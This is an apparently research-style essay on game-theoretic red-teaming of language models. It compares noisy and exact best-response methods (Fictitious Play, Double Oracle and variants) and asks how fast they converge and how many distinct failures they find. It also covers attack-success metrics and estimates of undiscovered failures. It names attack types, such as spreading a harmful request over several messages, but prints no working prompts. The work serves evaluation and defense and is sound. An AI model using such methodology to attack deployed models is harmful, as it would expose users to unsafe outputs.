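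On both versions of the bigger-number game, with n up to 1,000 numbers, the two methods without noise needed a number of rounds proportional to n. For ordinary Fictitious Play on the version with the bonus, we calculate about 5n rounds, with n to reach the top number and about 4n more to dilute its early moves. With 1,000 numbers, that is about 5,000 rounds, more than the 3,270 in one guaranteed run of SFP. The two methods with noise did much better, and there was little difference between them.

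The gains were also large on Morra, a game in which each player shows up to f fingers and makes a guess at the same time. Each combination of fingers and guess is a separate strategy, so there are f² strategies, or 10,000 when f is 100. Only the methods with noise found an approximate equilibrium quickly when f was large.

When Dziwoki and Horčík generated 100 games of each size with random payoffs between 0 and 1, the anticipatory method without noise needed the fewest rounds. Adding noise slowed it to about the speed of SFP. But comparing rounds favors the anticipatory method, because it calls the oracles four times a round and SFP calls them twice. If each call is a training run, SFP would need fewer runs wherever it takes less than twice as many rounds as the anticipatory method.

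In a random table, how well an attack does against one defender doesn't predict how well it does against the next. Exact best responses therefore don't move the players up one small step at a time, so adding noise helps much less. How much a red team could gain from SFP depends on whether its table of attacks and defenders is more like the bigger-number game or a random table.

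## Does perturbation also speed up Double Oracle?

SFP has low regret because players reply noisily to a running record of play. Double Oracle solves its restricted game again each round, so the mixture a player replies to can change completely between rounds, and the regret argument no longer applies. Dziwoki and Horčík defined a noisy version of Double Oracle, proved that it is fast on two games, and tested it on several others.

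Stochastic Double Oracle (SDO) works like this:

1. Solve the restricted game exactly, without noise.
2. For each player, add fresh noise to the payoff of every strategy in the full game against the opponent's half of that solution. Put the strategy with the best total on the player's list.
3. Compute the true best responses to the solution, and stop if exploitability is at most ε. Otherwise go back to step 1.

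The stopping test takes more computation in SDO than in Double Oracle, which already computes exact best responses to add to its strategy lists. An SDO round with the test needs two exact replies as well as the two noisy ones. SFP's test needs the same extra computation. If every reply is a training run, a red team would want to run the test only occasionally.

If the noise is small, the players can sometimes skip the test. Dinh and colleagues proved that Double Oracle still ends at an ε-equilibrium if its replies are only within ε of the best. When the noise lies between −w and w, a noisy reply is within 2w of the best. So if both noisy replies are already on the lists, neither player can gain more than 2w by switching. When payoffs run from 0 to 1, this guarantee is useful if w is 0.01 but worthless if w is 1.

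A round of SDO can also add no new strategy, because a noisy reply may repeat one already on the list. Double Oracle's limit on the number of rounds therefore doesn't apply to SDO. SDO still finishes eventually, since the true best response always has some chance of getting the highest total.

### Halfway to the top

In the bigger-number game without the bonus, the higher number wins 1, the lower loses 1 and a tie scores 0. Double Oracle needs n rounds if it starts from the lowest number and always picks the lowest winning reply. We rank the numbers from highest (rank 1) to lowest (rank n) and draw the noise uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5.

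Suppose the opponent plays the number with rank k. Each of the k − 1 higher numbers has a payoff of 1, so its noisy total lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The opponent's own number has a payoff of 0, so its noisy total is at most 0.5, and lower numbers have even lower payoffs. The reply is therefore one of the higher numbers, all equally likely, so its average rank is k/2.

In the restricted game, the player whose list contains the higher top number wins by playing it. The other player loses whatever it plays, so the solver may return any mixture for that player, and the winning player's reply to that mixture may be useless. But the losing player replies to the winning number and jumps above it.

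Let X be the rank of the best number held by the player behind. That player's next reply has an average rank of at most X/2. If the other player is now behind, this new number is the only one that matters among those it loses to, and its next reply beats that number. After two rounds, both players hold a number at least as good as the first reply, whose average rank is at most X/2. So X falls by at least half, on average, every two rounds.

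In drift theory, Kötzing and Krejca (2018) prove in *First-Hitting Times Under Additive Drift* that if a quantity can't go below zero and falls by at least δ per step on average, the expected time to reach zero is at most its starting value divided by δ. Here the quantity is ln X, which starts at ln n and reaches zero when both players hold the top number. The average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so ln X falls by at least ln 2 on average every two rounds. The expected number of rounds is therefore at most 1 + 2 log₂ n, or about 21 for 1,000 numbers.

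Dziwoki and Horčík use a related theorem, for quantities that shrink by a fixed fraction, and get 1 + 4 ln n. That is about 29 rounds for 1,000 numbers, where Double Oracle needs 1,000, and about 56 for a million. (Their version of the two-round step assumes that the average of a maximum is no greater than the larger of the two averages. This is false in general, but the argument above reaches the same conclusion without it.)

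Both bounds are loose. In every round, a player responds to the highest number found so far by picking a random number above it. The expected number of rounds before one player reaches the highest number is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1), which is about 7.5 for 1,000 numbers, and the other player reaches it at most one round later.

### Breaking ties is not smoothing

In this game, the noise only breaks ties at random among equally good replies. It can't lift a worse reply above a better one, because a winning number scores at least 1 more than any number that doesn't win, and two draws between −0.5 and 0.5 never differ by more than 1. The speed-up therefore comes entirely from avoiding unlucky tie-breaking. Double Oracle would be just as fast without noise if its oracle broke ties at random, and it would finish in two rounds if the oracle always chose the highest winning number.

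The bonus for winning by exactly one removes the ties. The next number up scores 2 and the other winning numbers score 1, so the same noise of ±0.5 never changes the reply, and SDO moves up one number at a time, like Double Oracle. SDO can skip numbers only if the noise is large enough for it to choose a slightly worse reply.

Dziwoki and Horčík therefore draw it from −1 to 1. The next number up then wins whenever its own noise is positive, which is half the time. When its noise is negative and many other numbers also win, one of them almost certainly has noise close to 1 and beats it. Dziwoki and Horčík calculate the exact chance that the next number up wins as

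1/2 + (1 − 2^(−(k−1)))/(k − 1),

which is 61% for k = 10 and 50.1% for k = 1,000. The average rank of the reply is at most ¾k, so a reply covers at least a quarter of the remaining distance on average, compared with half in the game without the bonus.

They conclude from this that SDO again needs O(log n) rounds. They write out the proof only for replies to a single number and say the rest is analogous, although restricted games with the bonus can also have mixed solutions. If the proof does extend to the remaining cases, the logarithm argument gives at most 1 + 2 ln n / ln(4/3) rounds, or about 49 for 1,000 numbers.

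How far a reply jumps depends on the width of the noise. When many numbers still beat the opponent's, the approximate figures are these:

| Noise drawn between | Chance that the next number up wins | Average rank of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 100% | k − 1 |
| −0.75 and 0.75 | 67% | 0.83k |
| −1 and 1 | 50% | 0.75k |
| −1.5 and 1.5 | 33% | 0.67k |

Wider noise gives longer jumps, but only up to a point. If the noise is much larger than every payoff difference, each reply is a random draw from all n numbers, and each player needs n rounds on average to draw the top one.

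The effect of the noise depends on its size relative to the payoff gaps. Suppose an attack tailored to the latest patch succeeds 70% of the time, while many broader attacks succeed 65% of the time. With noise of ±0.025, the attacker would never choose a broader attack, but with ±0.05 it would choose one about half the time. A red team would have to choose the noise width without knowing the gap. SFP is less sensitive to this choice because its noise fades as play goes on. SDO adds noise only to payoffs against the current solution, and if the noise distribution is fixed, the noise is as likely to overturn a gap of 0.05 in round 500 as in round 1.

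### Where noise helped and where it didn't

Dziwoki and Horčík used the same ε of 0.1 and worst-case starts as for SFP, and repeated each randomised run ten times. On both versions of the bigger-number game, with noise of ±1 added separately to every strategy, SDO needed fewer than 20 rounds at every size up to 1,000, while Double Oracle needed as many rounds as there were numbers. Adding noise to the parts that strategies share takes less computation. It also needed fewer rounds than Double Oracle on these games, but more than adding noise to each strategy separately.

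SDO also needed fewer rounds than Double Oracle on Morra and on Colonel Blotto, where two players each divide a budget of units among battlefields and try to outnumber the other on as many as possible. The Blotto games had five battlefields, so a budget of 20 units could be split in 10,626 ways. The noise in these experiments was much smaller, at ±0.01 or ±0.001. There were also fewer rounds to save, since Double Oracle without noise solved Morra in under 100 rounds even with 10,000 strategies.

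It is hard to say how much of the gain on Morra and Blotto came from smoothing. Double Oracle broke ties by taking the lowest-numbered strategy, and ties are common in Blotto. If the opponent treats all battlefields alike, moving the same units to different battlefields gives an equally good reply. A fair comparison would include Double Oracle with random tie-breaking, which Dziwoki and Horčík did not report. The bonus game is much better evidence for smoothing, because the next number up is the only best reply to any single number.

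On games with random payoffs, noise did not speed up Double Oracle, and too much noise slowed it down. Dziwoki and Horčík report this in words, without figures. They find it unsurprising because best responses in random games are already erratic. As with SFP, there is no sequence of small steps to skip, so noise replaces the best reply with a worse one, which uses up a round and may do little to reduce exploitability.

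Random games also tend to have large equilibria. Dinh and colleagues cite a theorem that in symmetric random games, an equilibrium uses about half of the available strategies on average. Since SDO adds at most one strategy per player per round, finding such an equilibrium exactly in a game with 1,000 strategies per player would take about 500 rounds, however good the replies are. Zhang and Sandholm's string-guessing game is the extreme case, because its only equilibrium uses every string.

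This limit applies to exact solutions. Every zero-sum game has an ε-equilibrium that uses a number of strategies proportional to log n, so SDO could conceivably find one in O(log n) rounds on every game. Dziwoki and Horčík left that question open, and no later paper seems to have settled it as of early December 2026. Ruilan Wang, Francisco Aristi Reina and Katerina Papadaki, who introduced Virtual Double Oracle, note that even Double Oracle without noise still lacks a bound on how fast exploitability falls.

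### Speeding up without noise

Online Double Oracle (ODO) and Virtual Double Oracle (VDO) use ordinary best responses. They save computation on the restricted games by updating strategy weights with the exponential rule that SFP is based on.

ODO resets the weights to equal whenever a new strategy is added. Each reset starts a new learning period with its own regret. If each player has found k strategies after T rounds, adding up the regrets gives an exploitability of at most √(2k ln k / T). Nobody has proved a useful upper limit on k. For a million strategies, this bound is lower than SFP's only if each player finds no more than 10.

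VDO, published in November 2026, avoids the resets by giving each new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start. This takes only one evaluation, because a strategy's total payoff against all past play equals its payoff against the opponent's average strategy times the number of rounds. Papadaki and colleagues prove a rate of O(√(k/T)), which removes the factor √(ln k), or about 2.1 for 100 strategies. The proof assumes that the total penalty for inserting new strategies grows no faster than k. In tests on random matrices and two poker games, this penalty stayed below 4 per strategy. The rate covers only switches to strategies already found, so full exploitability can be higher.

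Dinh and colleagues reported that ODO beat Double Oracle on almost all of 15 games. In many of these games, few strategies matter. For example, one table of 888 agents from AlphaStar, a system that plays StarCraft, has an equilibrium that uses only three. But the comparison counts every step Double Oracle takes while solving a restricted game, and there can be thousands of these steps. A red team that spends most of its budget on training would care more about the number of best responses.

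Papadaki and colleagues compared the methods after 200 best responses per player. The figures below are half the exploitability divided by the game's largest payoff, so lower is better. Discounted VDO gives past play less influence on the new weights, and the best discount for each game was chosen afterwards.

| Game | ODO | VDO | Discounted VDO | Double Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.0019 | 0.0018 | 0.0012 | about 0 |
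| Leduc poker | 0.0142 | 0.0097 | 0.0099 | 0.0048 |
| Leduc, eight cards | 0.0139 | 0.0078 | 0.0082 | 0.0050 |
| Goofspiel, four cards | 0.172 | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| Colonel Blotto | 0.0260 | 0.0915 | 0.0086 | about 0 |
| Liar's Dice | 0.333 | 0.249 | 0.248 | 0.104 |

VDO beat ODO on five of the six games, but plain Double Oracle had the lowest exploitability on all six. Dinh and colleagues had found that ODO beat Double Oracle on Kuhn and Leduc poker, also comparing them by number of best responses. However, Papadaki and colleagues tested a different version of ODO, which responds to the opponent's average play over the whole run, not just since the last reset, and looks for new strategies less often.

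Papadaki and colleagues also tested imperfect oracles, including one that replaced the best action with a random one 10% of the time at each decision point. This is cruder than adding noise to payoffs, because it makes large mistakes as readily as small ones. ODO still found better sets of strategies with this oracle on four of the six games, measured by the exploitability of each restricted game's solution. On Blotto, exploitability fell from 0.053 to 0.020. VDO's sets improved only on Blotto and got worse on four games. Papadaki and colleagues suggest that VDO gives too much weight to early, noisy replies, and heavier discounting often helped.

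## Is reaching equilibrium sooner the same as finding failures sooner?

No, a method can reach equilibrium quickly and still be poor at all three things a red team usually wants, which are to find a first failure soon, to find many distinct types of failure for the queries it uses, and to leave no severe failure for someone else to find. Dziwoki and Horčík's theorems bound only the number of rounds until exploitability falls below ε.

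### The attack that nobody plays

We can add an attack C to the earlier example with two attacks and two defenders. Attack C spreads a harmful request over several messages and works 30% of the time against either defender.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Defender 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Whatever mix of defenders the developer uses, either A or B succeeds at least 40% of the time, so C, which succeeds 30% of the time, is never a best response. Fictitious Play and Double Oracle never try C unless they happen to start with it, so exploitability can fall to zero while C stays undiscovered. The equilibrium guarantees that no attack in the table succeeds more than 40% of the time against an even split of the two defenders, but it doesn't identify the attacks that succeed less often.

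A noisy attacker does find C. With Gumbel noise of scale 0.1 on the success rates, it picks C about 16% of the time against an even split. This is a benefit of smoothing, but it is unrelated to faster convergence, because C is not part of the equilibrium.

In the bigger-number game, faster convergence means finding fewer attacks. Double Oracle lists all 1,000 numbers by the time it reaches the highest, while Stochastic Double Oracle reached it in under 20 rounds and so tried at most about 20 attacks. Skipping the lower numbers is harmless in the game, because a defender who plays the highest number beats every attack below it. But if each weaker attack needs its own patch, the faster method misses about 980 failures that the developer needs to know about.

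Noise also doesn't shorten the time to the first failure if the attacker already knows the success rates. Against defender 1, attack B needs 1.7 attempts on average. With noise of scale 0.5, the attacker uses A or C in 48% of its attempts, and the average rises to 2.4. Noise can help when the attacker's estimates are wrong, because an attacker that keeps repeating a useless attack never finds a failure.

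The table doesn't include severity. The developer could multiply each success rate by a severity score, but a failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would need a score 4,000 times that of an attack that works 40% of the time to carry equal weight. Someone would also have to find the rare failure before it could be scored.

### An invented model with ten failure types

Suppose a defender has ten failure types, all equally easy to trigger. The attacker makes 20 attempts a round, and the developer then completely patches every type the attacker found.

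An attacker that always repeats its single best attack spends all 20 attempts on one type. It finds one type a round and needs ten rounds. An attacker that picks a type at random for each attempt has a 12% chance of missing any given type, so in the first round it finds on average

10 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 8.8 types.

The perturbed attacker finds all ten failure types in about two rounds. Spreading out may mean using weaker attacks, so suppose only half of its attempts succeed. Each attempt then triggers a given type with probability 0.05, and the 20 attempts in the first round find 10 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 6.4 types on average.

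With one attempt a round, the random attacker loses its advantage. Each time the repeating attacker finds a type, the developer patches it, so the attacker's best attack becomes one of the remaining types, and it finds all ten in ten rounds without any noise. The random attacker can't beat that, and if it ignores the patches, it keeps trying types that no longer work and needs about 29 rounds. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) uses patches this way on purpose. It periodically trains the defender on the attacks found so far, which lowers the reward for repeating them, and restarts the attacker from its original weights so that it has to look for different attacks.

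In Smooth Fictitious Play, each player adds one strategy a round, so the theorem corresponds to the one-attempt case, where spreading attempts out gains nothing in this model. The gain comes from making many attempts between patches, which the theorem doesn't cover. With two attempts a round, spreading does about as well as not spreading if only half of the spread-out attempts succeed.

Which attacker is more efficient depends on how much work an attempt takes relative to a patch. Repeating the best attack once a round takes 10 attempts and 10 patches, while spreading 20 attempts across attacks each round takes about 39 attempts and two patches. If every patch requires a training run, the second attacker is probably more efficient.

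The model leaves out much of what happens in real red-teaming. Real failure types aren't equally easy to trigger, and randomising helps much less when one type dominates. If 91% of attempts trigger one type and each of the other nine gets 1%, 20 attempts find only 2.6 types on average. Real patches can also reopen old types or close neighbouring ones, and closing neighbouring ones makes it less valuable to spread attempts across types. The attacker in the model knows how to trigger all ten types from the start, but for a real red team, thinking of a new type may be most of the work.

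### Which attacker looks better?

Attack success rate (ASR) can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test cases in which at least one attempt succeeds. Wallace and colleagues use the second meaning when they plot GPT-Red's success against the number of queries. If each attempt at a test case succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

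The success rate per attempt and the success rate per test case can differ greatly. Suppose that each test case is a harmful request, and that 20 out of 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do. Both rates are then 20%, however many attempts the attacker makes. If every request succeeds one time in five, the rate per attempt is still 20%, but with 49 attempts per request, the rate per test case is almost 100%.

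*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this. The study sent 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 models, drawing 49 responses to each prompt under each of 49 sampling settings. As the settings made the responses more random, the success rate per attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate per test case rose because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one. The randomness here was in the defender's responses, but noise in the attacker would have the same effect if it spread successes over more test cases. The paper also criticises a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 tries at each prompt and another scored 31% with one try. Even a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

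Neither rate counts distinct failures. *Jailbreak-Zero*, by Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), adds two measures that come closer. The attacker gets 10,000 generations for each of 14 safety policies, such as those on privacy or hate speech. Coverage is the share of policies for which it produces more than 1,000 successful prompts that differ enough in wording. Topic diversity is the average number of topics per policy that a program finds when it groups a sample of 1,000 successful prompts by meaning. One trained attacker had an ASR of 56.2%, coverage of 93% and 182 topics per policy. Another, trained on data with near-duplicates removed, found almost twice as many topics (346), although its ASR was lower, at 52.5%, and it covered one policy fewer.

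Coverage can also hide discoveries, because an attacker with 900 different successes under every policy would score zero. Topic diversity can overcount them, because a single patch may stop a trick on all fifty topics where it works. One of the rules suggested in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) is more useful for a red team that patches what it finds. It counts a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it. The number of new failures under a fixed query budget then directly measures discovery. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar measure, the number of unique confirmed failures per unit of time, alongside their severity and how reliably they recur.

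Noise can inflate a diversity score without finding any failures, because gibberish is unlike any previous attack. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore excludes gibberish before scoring. It gives each remaining prompt a higher diversity score when the attacker has written fewer similar ones, then multiplies that score by the harmfulness of the response, so a novel prompt that gets a harmless answer adds little.

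The choice of measure matters a lot in the ten-type model. The table compares the two attackers over 20 attempts, assuming half of the spread-out attempts succeed and treating each failure type as one test case. The last row assumes the spreading attacker ignores the patches.

| Measure | Repeats its best attack | Spreads its attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ASR per attempt | 100% | 50% |
| ASR per test case | 10% | 64% |
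| Distinct failure types found | 1 | 6.4 |
| Average attempts to first failure | 1 | 2 |
| ASR per attempt in the next round | 100% | 18% |

The last row is the most misleading. The repeating attacker still succeeds every time because it has left nine types unpatched, while the spreading attacker does badly because it has already found most of the types.

A similar reversal appears in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), which ran language models repeatedly against the same insecure system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully broke in on 85% of runs and GPT-4o-mini on 56%, but GPT-4o-mini took 98 different paths in 100 runs. At most 56 of those paths were successful, because the other runs did not fully break in.

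### Failures not yet found

A discovery curve plots the number of distinct failure types found against the number of attempts. In the ten-type model, it rises steeply, then flattens at ten. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that, for language models in a given field of use, the number of recurring types grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of failures observed. At that rate, each doubling of the observed failures would add about the same number of new types. (This logarithm is unrelated to the log n in the theorem about Smooth Fictitious Play.) The proposal is based on final totals from existing lists of errors, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested it by measuring a discovery curve.

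A red team can estimate how much is missing without knowing the shape of the curve. The 1953 Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation is of a new type as the share of observations so far whose type has appeared exactly once. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) tested it on simulated software with 20 equally common bugs. After 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true chance averaged 7.7%. Despite the paper's title, the estimate is an upper bound only on average. With 25 reports, it was too low in 47% of the simulations.

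The estimate depends on who does the sampling. In the ten-type model, the repeating attacker sees one type 20 times and no type exactly once, so the estimate is zero while nine types remain unfound. Zero is correct for that attacker's next attempt on the unpatched defender, but it doesn't predict what users or other attackers will find. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make the same distinction between real users and programs that test software with random inputs.

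Li and colleagues provide an upper bound on the chance of a new failure that stays valid even if the developer checks it after every test and stops as soon as it is low enough. The idea can be illustrated by a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that this chance is below 10%. At the highest stakes, every test without a new failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1, and every new failure cuts it to a tenth. If the chance is 10% or more, these bets don't gain money on average, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The gambler would reach 20 units if the first 32 tests found no new failure. The actual method averages over many stakes and starting times. On records of real coding-agent sessions, with 538 categories of failure, the bound fell below 10% after 3,045 sessions on average.

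The bound relies on the chance of a new failure never rising during testing, but retraining a defender can bring old weaknesses back. It also counts all failures equally, so a rare but catastrophic one can remain when the bound is low. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how little a clean result shows about rare failures. Passing 520 independent tests is 77% as likely for a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 as for one with a rate of 1 in 2,000. A better attacker can provide much stronger evidence, but only if it succeeds more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attack divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it breaks 90% of both, a failed attack gives no evidence about whether the model is safe, even though the attacker's ASR against unsafe models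 is the same.

Noise could help a red team estimate what it has missed. Li and colleagues can correct for the difference between a red team's tests and ordinary use if the team knows how much more or less likely each input was in testing than in ordinary use, and if no input was too heavily under-sampled. An attacker that plays only exact best responses never tries most inputs, so no correction can recover what they would have shown. A perturbed attacker gives every attack on its list some chance, though that chance can become tiny as the noise fades. A simpler solution is to draw a tenth of the tests from ordinary use, which ensures that no input is more than ten times rarer in testing than in ordinary use.

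## Why does the guarantee fail when strategies cannot be enumerated?

Smooth Fictitious Play (SFP) requires fresh noise for every pure strategy in every round. Dziwoki and Horčík, who call the method Stochastic Fictitious Play, acknowledge that in a general game this means going through all the strategies one by one. Their theorem counts only rounds, so it leaves out this computation, which is prohibitive for an attacker that writes free text.

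### 10¹⁰⁰ prompts

Suppose the attacker's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read and write) and every attack is 20 tokens long. There are then 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible attacks. The natural logarithm of this number is only about 230, so for ε = 0.1 the theorem's formula gives

T = ((2 + √(2 × 230)) / 0.1)² ≈ 55,000 rounds.

That is about 17 times as many as for 1,000 strategies. But each round requires 10¹⁰⁰ payoffs and as many noise draws. At a billion attacks per second, one round would take 10⁹¹ seconds, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Excluding gibberish, which makes up most of these prompts, would still leave too many. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10²⁰ prompts, and a round would take over 3,000 years.

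The problem is worse on the defender's side. In the theorem, n is the larger of the two players' strategy counts. If every setting of a billion 16-bit weights counts as a different defender, the formula gives about two trillion rounds, so even the number of rounds is impractical.

SFP would also start slowly if someone could run it. Suppose exactly one of the 10¹⁰⁰ attacks works, and it works every time. An attacker that plays an exact best response finds it in the first round. The perturbed attacker starts by sending random prompts and needs about 1,260 rounds before it is as likely to send the working attack as all the others combined.

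### What ordinary best responses can do

An attacker that cannot list its strategies could still use ordinary best responses, but Hazan and Koren proved a limit on what these can achieve. In their model, an algorithm can ask for the payoff of a single pair of strategies, or for a best response to a mixture that it writes out as a list of strategies and weights. Each answer takes one unit of time. With N strategies per player, no algorithm can reliably get within 1/4 of the game's value on every game in less than about √N/log³N time. For 10¹⁰⁰ strategies, that is roughly 10⁴² units of time.

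The same paper gives an algorithm that nearly matches this limit. It samples about √N strategies at random, which will probably include a fairly good one, and uses best responses to improve on them. Without a best-response oracle, the time needed grows in proportion to N, so for 10¹⁰⁰ strategies the oracle reduces the time from roughly 10¹⁰⁰ steps to roughly 10⁵⁰.

In the game used to prove the lower bound, each strategy is a string of binary digits with a hidden height. Two strings are neighbours if they differ in one digit, and only one string, the peak, has no higher neighbour. The attacker receives 1 if its string is higher than the defender's and 0 otherwise, except that if both choose the peak, the payoff is 1/4 or 3/4, depending on whether the peak's height is even or odd. Both players choose the peak at equilibrium, so this payoff is the value of the game, and estimating it requires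 learning about the peak.

When the algorithm requests a best response, the oracle returns the highest string among those in the mixture and their neighbours. This answer is correct because any string higher than everything in the mixture wins every time, but it moves the algorithm only one step uphill. David Aldous showed in 1983 that some landscapes of this kind take a huge number of steps to search, and Scott Aaronson later strengthened the result to √N steps, up to logarithmic factors.

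The oracle is unhelpful here because of how it breaks ties among winning strings. If it picked one at random, it would reach the peak in a few hundred calls. The theorem therefore assumes a worst-case oracle as well as a worst-case game. A trained attacker might come close to that worst case, though, since attackers often learn by varying prompts that already worked, which tends to produce neighbouring strings.

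Dziwoki and Horčík describe the theorem as setting a minimum number of rounds. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026), in *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning*, point out that it sets a minimum total running time instead. In the landscape game, a single call with a mixture of all N strings would return the peak, but writing out that mixture would take N steps. The distinction hardly matters for Fictitious Play and Double Oracle, because they add at most one new strategy per player in each round. The number of rounds they need is therefore about the number of strategies the theorem requires them to examine.

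Attias and colleagues also prove that making too few calls limits how well a learner can predict yes-or-no labels chosen by an adversary. If the learner makes 100 calls over a million predictions, then on some simple problems it will make at least 4,900 more mistakes, on average, than the best fixed rule, however much it computes between calls.

### Why log n and √N are both right

The two results assume different oracles. An ordinary best-response oracle returns one strategy, while a perturbed one has to compare noisy payoffs for all of them. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design* (Dudík, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2017) explains that an ordinary oracle generally can't do this. Adding noise to the payoff of the attack it returns doesn't change which attack it selected. Dziwoki and Horčík likewise conclude from Hazan and Koren's theorem that a logarithmic number of rounds requires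 a more powerful oracle.

*Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026) discusses algorithms that see the payoffs of all strategies against a chosen mixture with each query. An algorithm with that much access doesn't need noise. Methods published by Nemirovski in 2004 and Nesterov in 2005 need on the order of √(log m · log n)/ε queries, where m and n are the players' numbers of strategies.

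The table compares the approaches for 10¹⁰⁰ strategies per player and ε = 0.1. The last two rows leave out constants, and the last also leaves out logarithmic factors.

| Method | Rounds or queries | Strategies examined each time | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFP | 55,000 | 10¹⁰⁰ | about 10¹⁰⁵ |
| Nemirovski's and Nesterov's methods | 2,300 | 10¹⁰⁰ | about 10¹⁰³ |
| Hazan and Koren's algorithm | 10⁵² | a few | about 10⁵² |

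SFP needs few rounds because its oracle does so much computation in each one. In total, SFP uses far more computation than Hazan and Koren's algorithm, although neither could run on a game this large.

### Good attacks are not best responses

A red team doesn't have even an ordinary best-response oracle. A trained attacker returns a good attack, but nobody knows how much better the best one is. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found more working attacks than human red-teamers in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest. But they also report that it kept improving as they gave it more computation per attack, so the attacks it found with less computation can't all have been best responses. The search method also mattered in a test with a different attacker model, where refining drafts one after another succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts.

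Some guarantees still hold when the errors are small. Dinh and colleagues' result for Double Oracle, for example, allows replies within ε of the best. In Dudík and colleagues' analysis of perturbed play, an error of ε in every round adds ε to the bound on average regret. More rounds don't remove this term, so if the attacker may fall 0.1 short of the best reply each time, the bound never drops below 0.1. To use either result, a red team would need a limit on the attacker's error, and training doesn't provide one.

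Poker experiments give an idea of how large the error can be. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning and search to train an opponent to exploit a player with a fixed strategy. In Leduc poker, a game small enough to compute exploitability exactly, the neural-network version of this opponent found 86% of the true exploitability of a player who moves at random. They then used three simple players in a version of two-player Texas hold'em to compare how much of the true exploitability was found by the trained opponent and by local best response, a shallow search that relies on a hand-written poker rule.

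| Player under attack | Trained opponent | Local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Moves at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each method underestimated the exploitability of one of the three players by about a third, and that player was different for each method. A red team can reduce the risk of such errors by running several different attackers and keeping the best result. But Timbers and colleagues could detect the errors only because they knew the true values, and no such value is known for a language model.

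### The stopping test

The stopping test for SFP and Double Oracle needs the true best response for each side. If a red team instead uses the best attack and defender it has found, any error other than sampling error makes its exploitability estimate too low, because the true best attack succeeds at least as often as the one found, and the true best defender concedes no more than the one found.

In the example with two attacks and two defenders, the equilibrium success rate is 0.4 and measured exploitability is zero. If there is another attack that works 90% of the time against both defenders, but nobody has found it, true exploitability is 0.5, and the red team would stop because measured exploitability is still zero. Measured exploitability also falls when the attacker gets worse, so an attacker that has narrowed to a few attacks can make the defender look improved.

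Random testing can't replace enumeration, because it can miss working attacks even when there are many of them. If one in ten billion of 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts works, there are 10⁹⁰ working attacks, but a random sample of 100,000 prompts has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one. Finding no working attack in such a sample is therefore weak evidence against failures this rare, as Kaur's formula also implies.

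Timbers and colleagues also suggest measuring how much training it takes to exploit a player. A chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as one that always resigns, but it is much harder to learn to beat. A red team could report how much computation it spent before its first success, or in total if it never succeeded. This is useful information about the defender, but it can't replace ε in the stopping test.

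### Is the worst case realistic?

One reason to be more hopeful is that a near-optimal mix of strategies never has to be large. Lipton and Young proved in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the opponent has n strategies, a player can get within ε of the game's value by choosing evenly among about ln n/(2ε²) strategies, some of which may be repeats. Ingo Althöfer proved the same result independently. Against 10¹⁰⁰ attacks, an even mix of about 11,500 defenders can keep every attack's success rate at most 0.1 above the game's value.

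If we draw k defenders at random from the optimal mix, the chance that a given attack's average success rate against them exceeds the value by ε or more is at most exp(−2kε²). When k is larger than ln n/(2ε²), this chance is less than 1/n, so the expected number of the n attacks that do so well is less than one. There must therefore be at least one draw against which no attack does so well.

However, the proof samples from the optimal mix, which the developer doesn't have. It shows that a small mix exists without giving a practical way to find it. The landscape game has an even smaller solution, in which both players choose the peak, but finding it still takes about √N time.

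The other reason is that real attacks have a lot in common. Two wordings of the same trick will often work on the same defenders, so 10¹⁰⁰ prompts may behave like a much smaller number of distinct strategies. *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (2023) gives an algorithm that approximately solves infinite zero-sum games with a finite number of best-response calls, provided that a measure of the game's complexity is finite. The responses can be approximate, but each must be guaranteed to be within ε of the best. Dudík and colleagues identify kinds of structure that let strategies share noise, so the player doesn't need a separate draw for each one.

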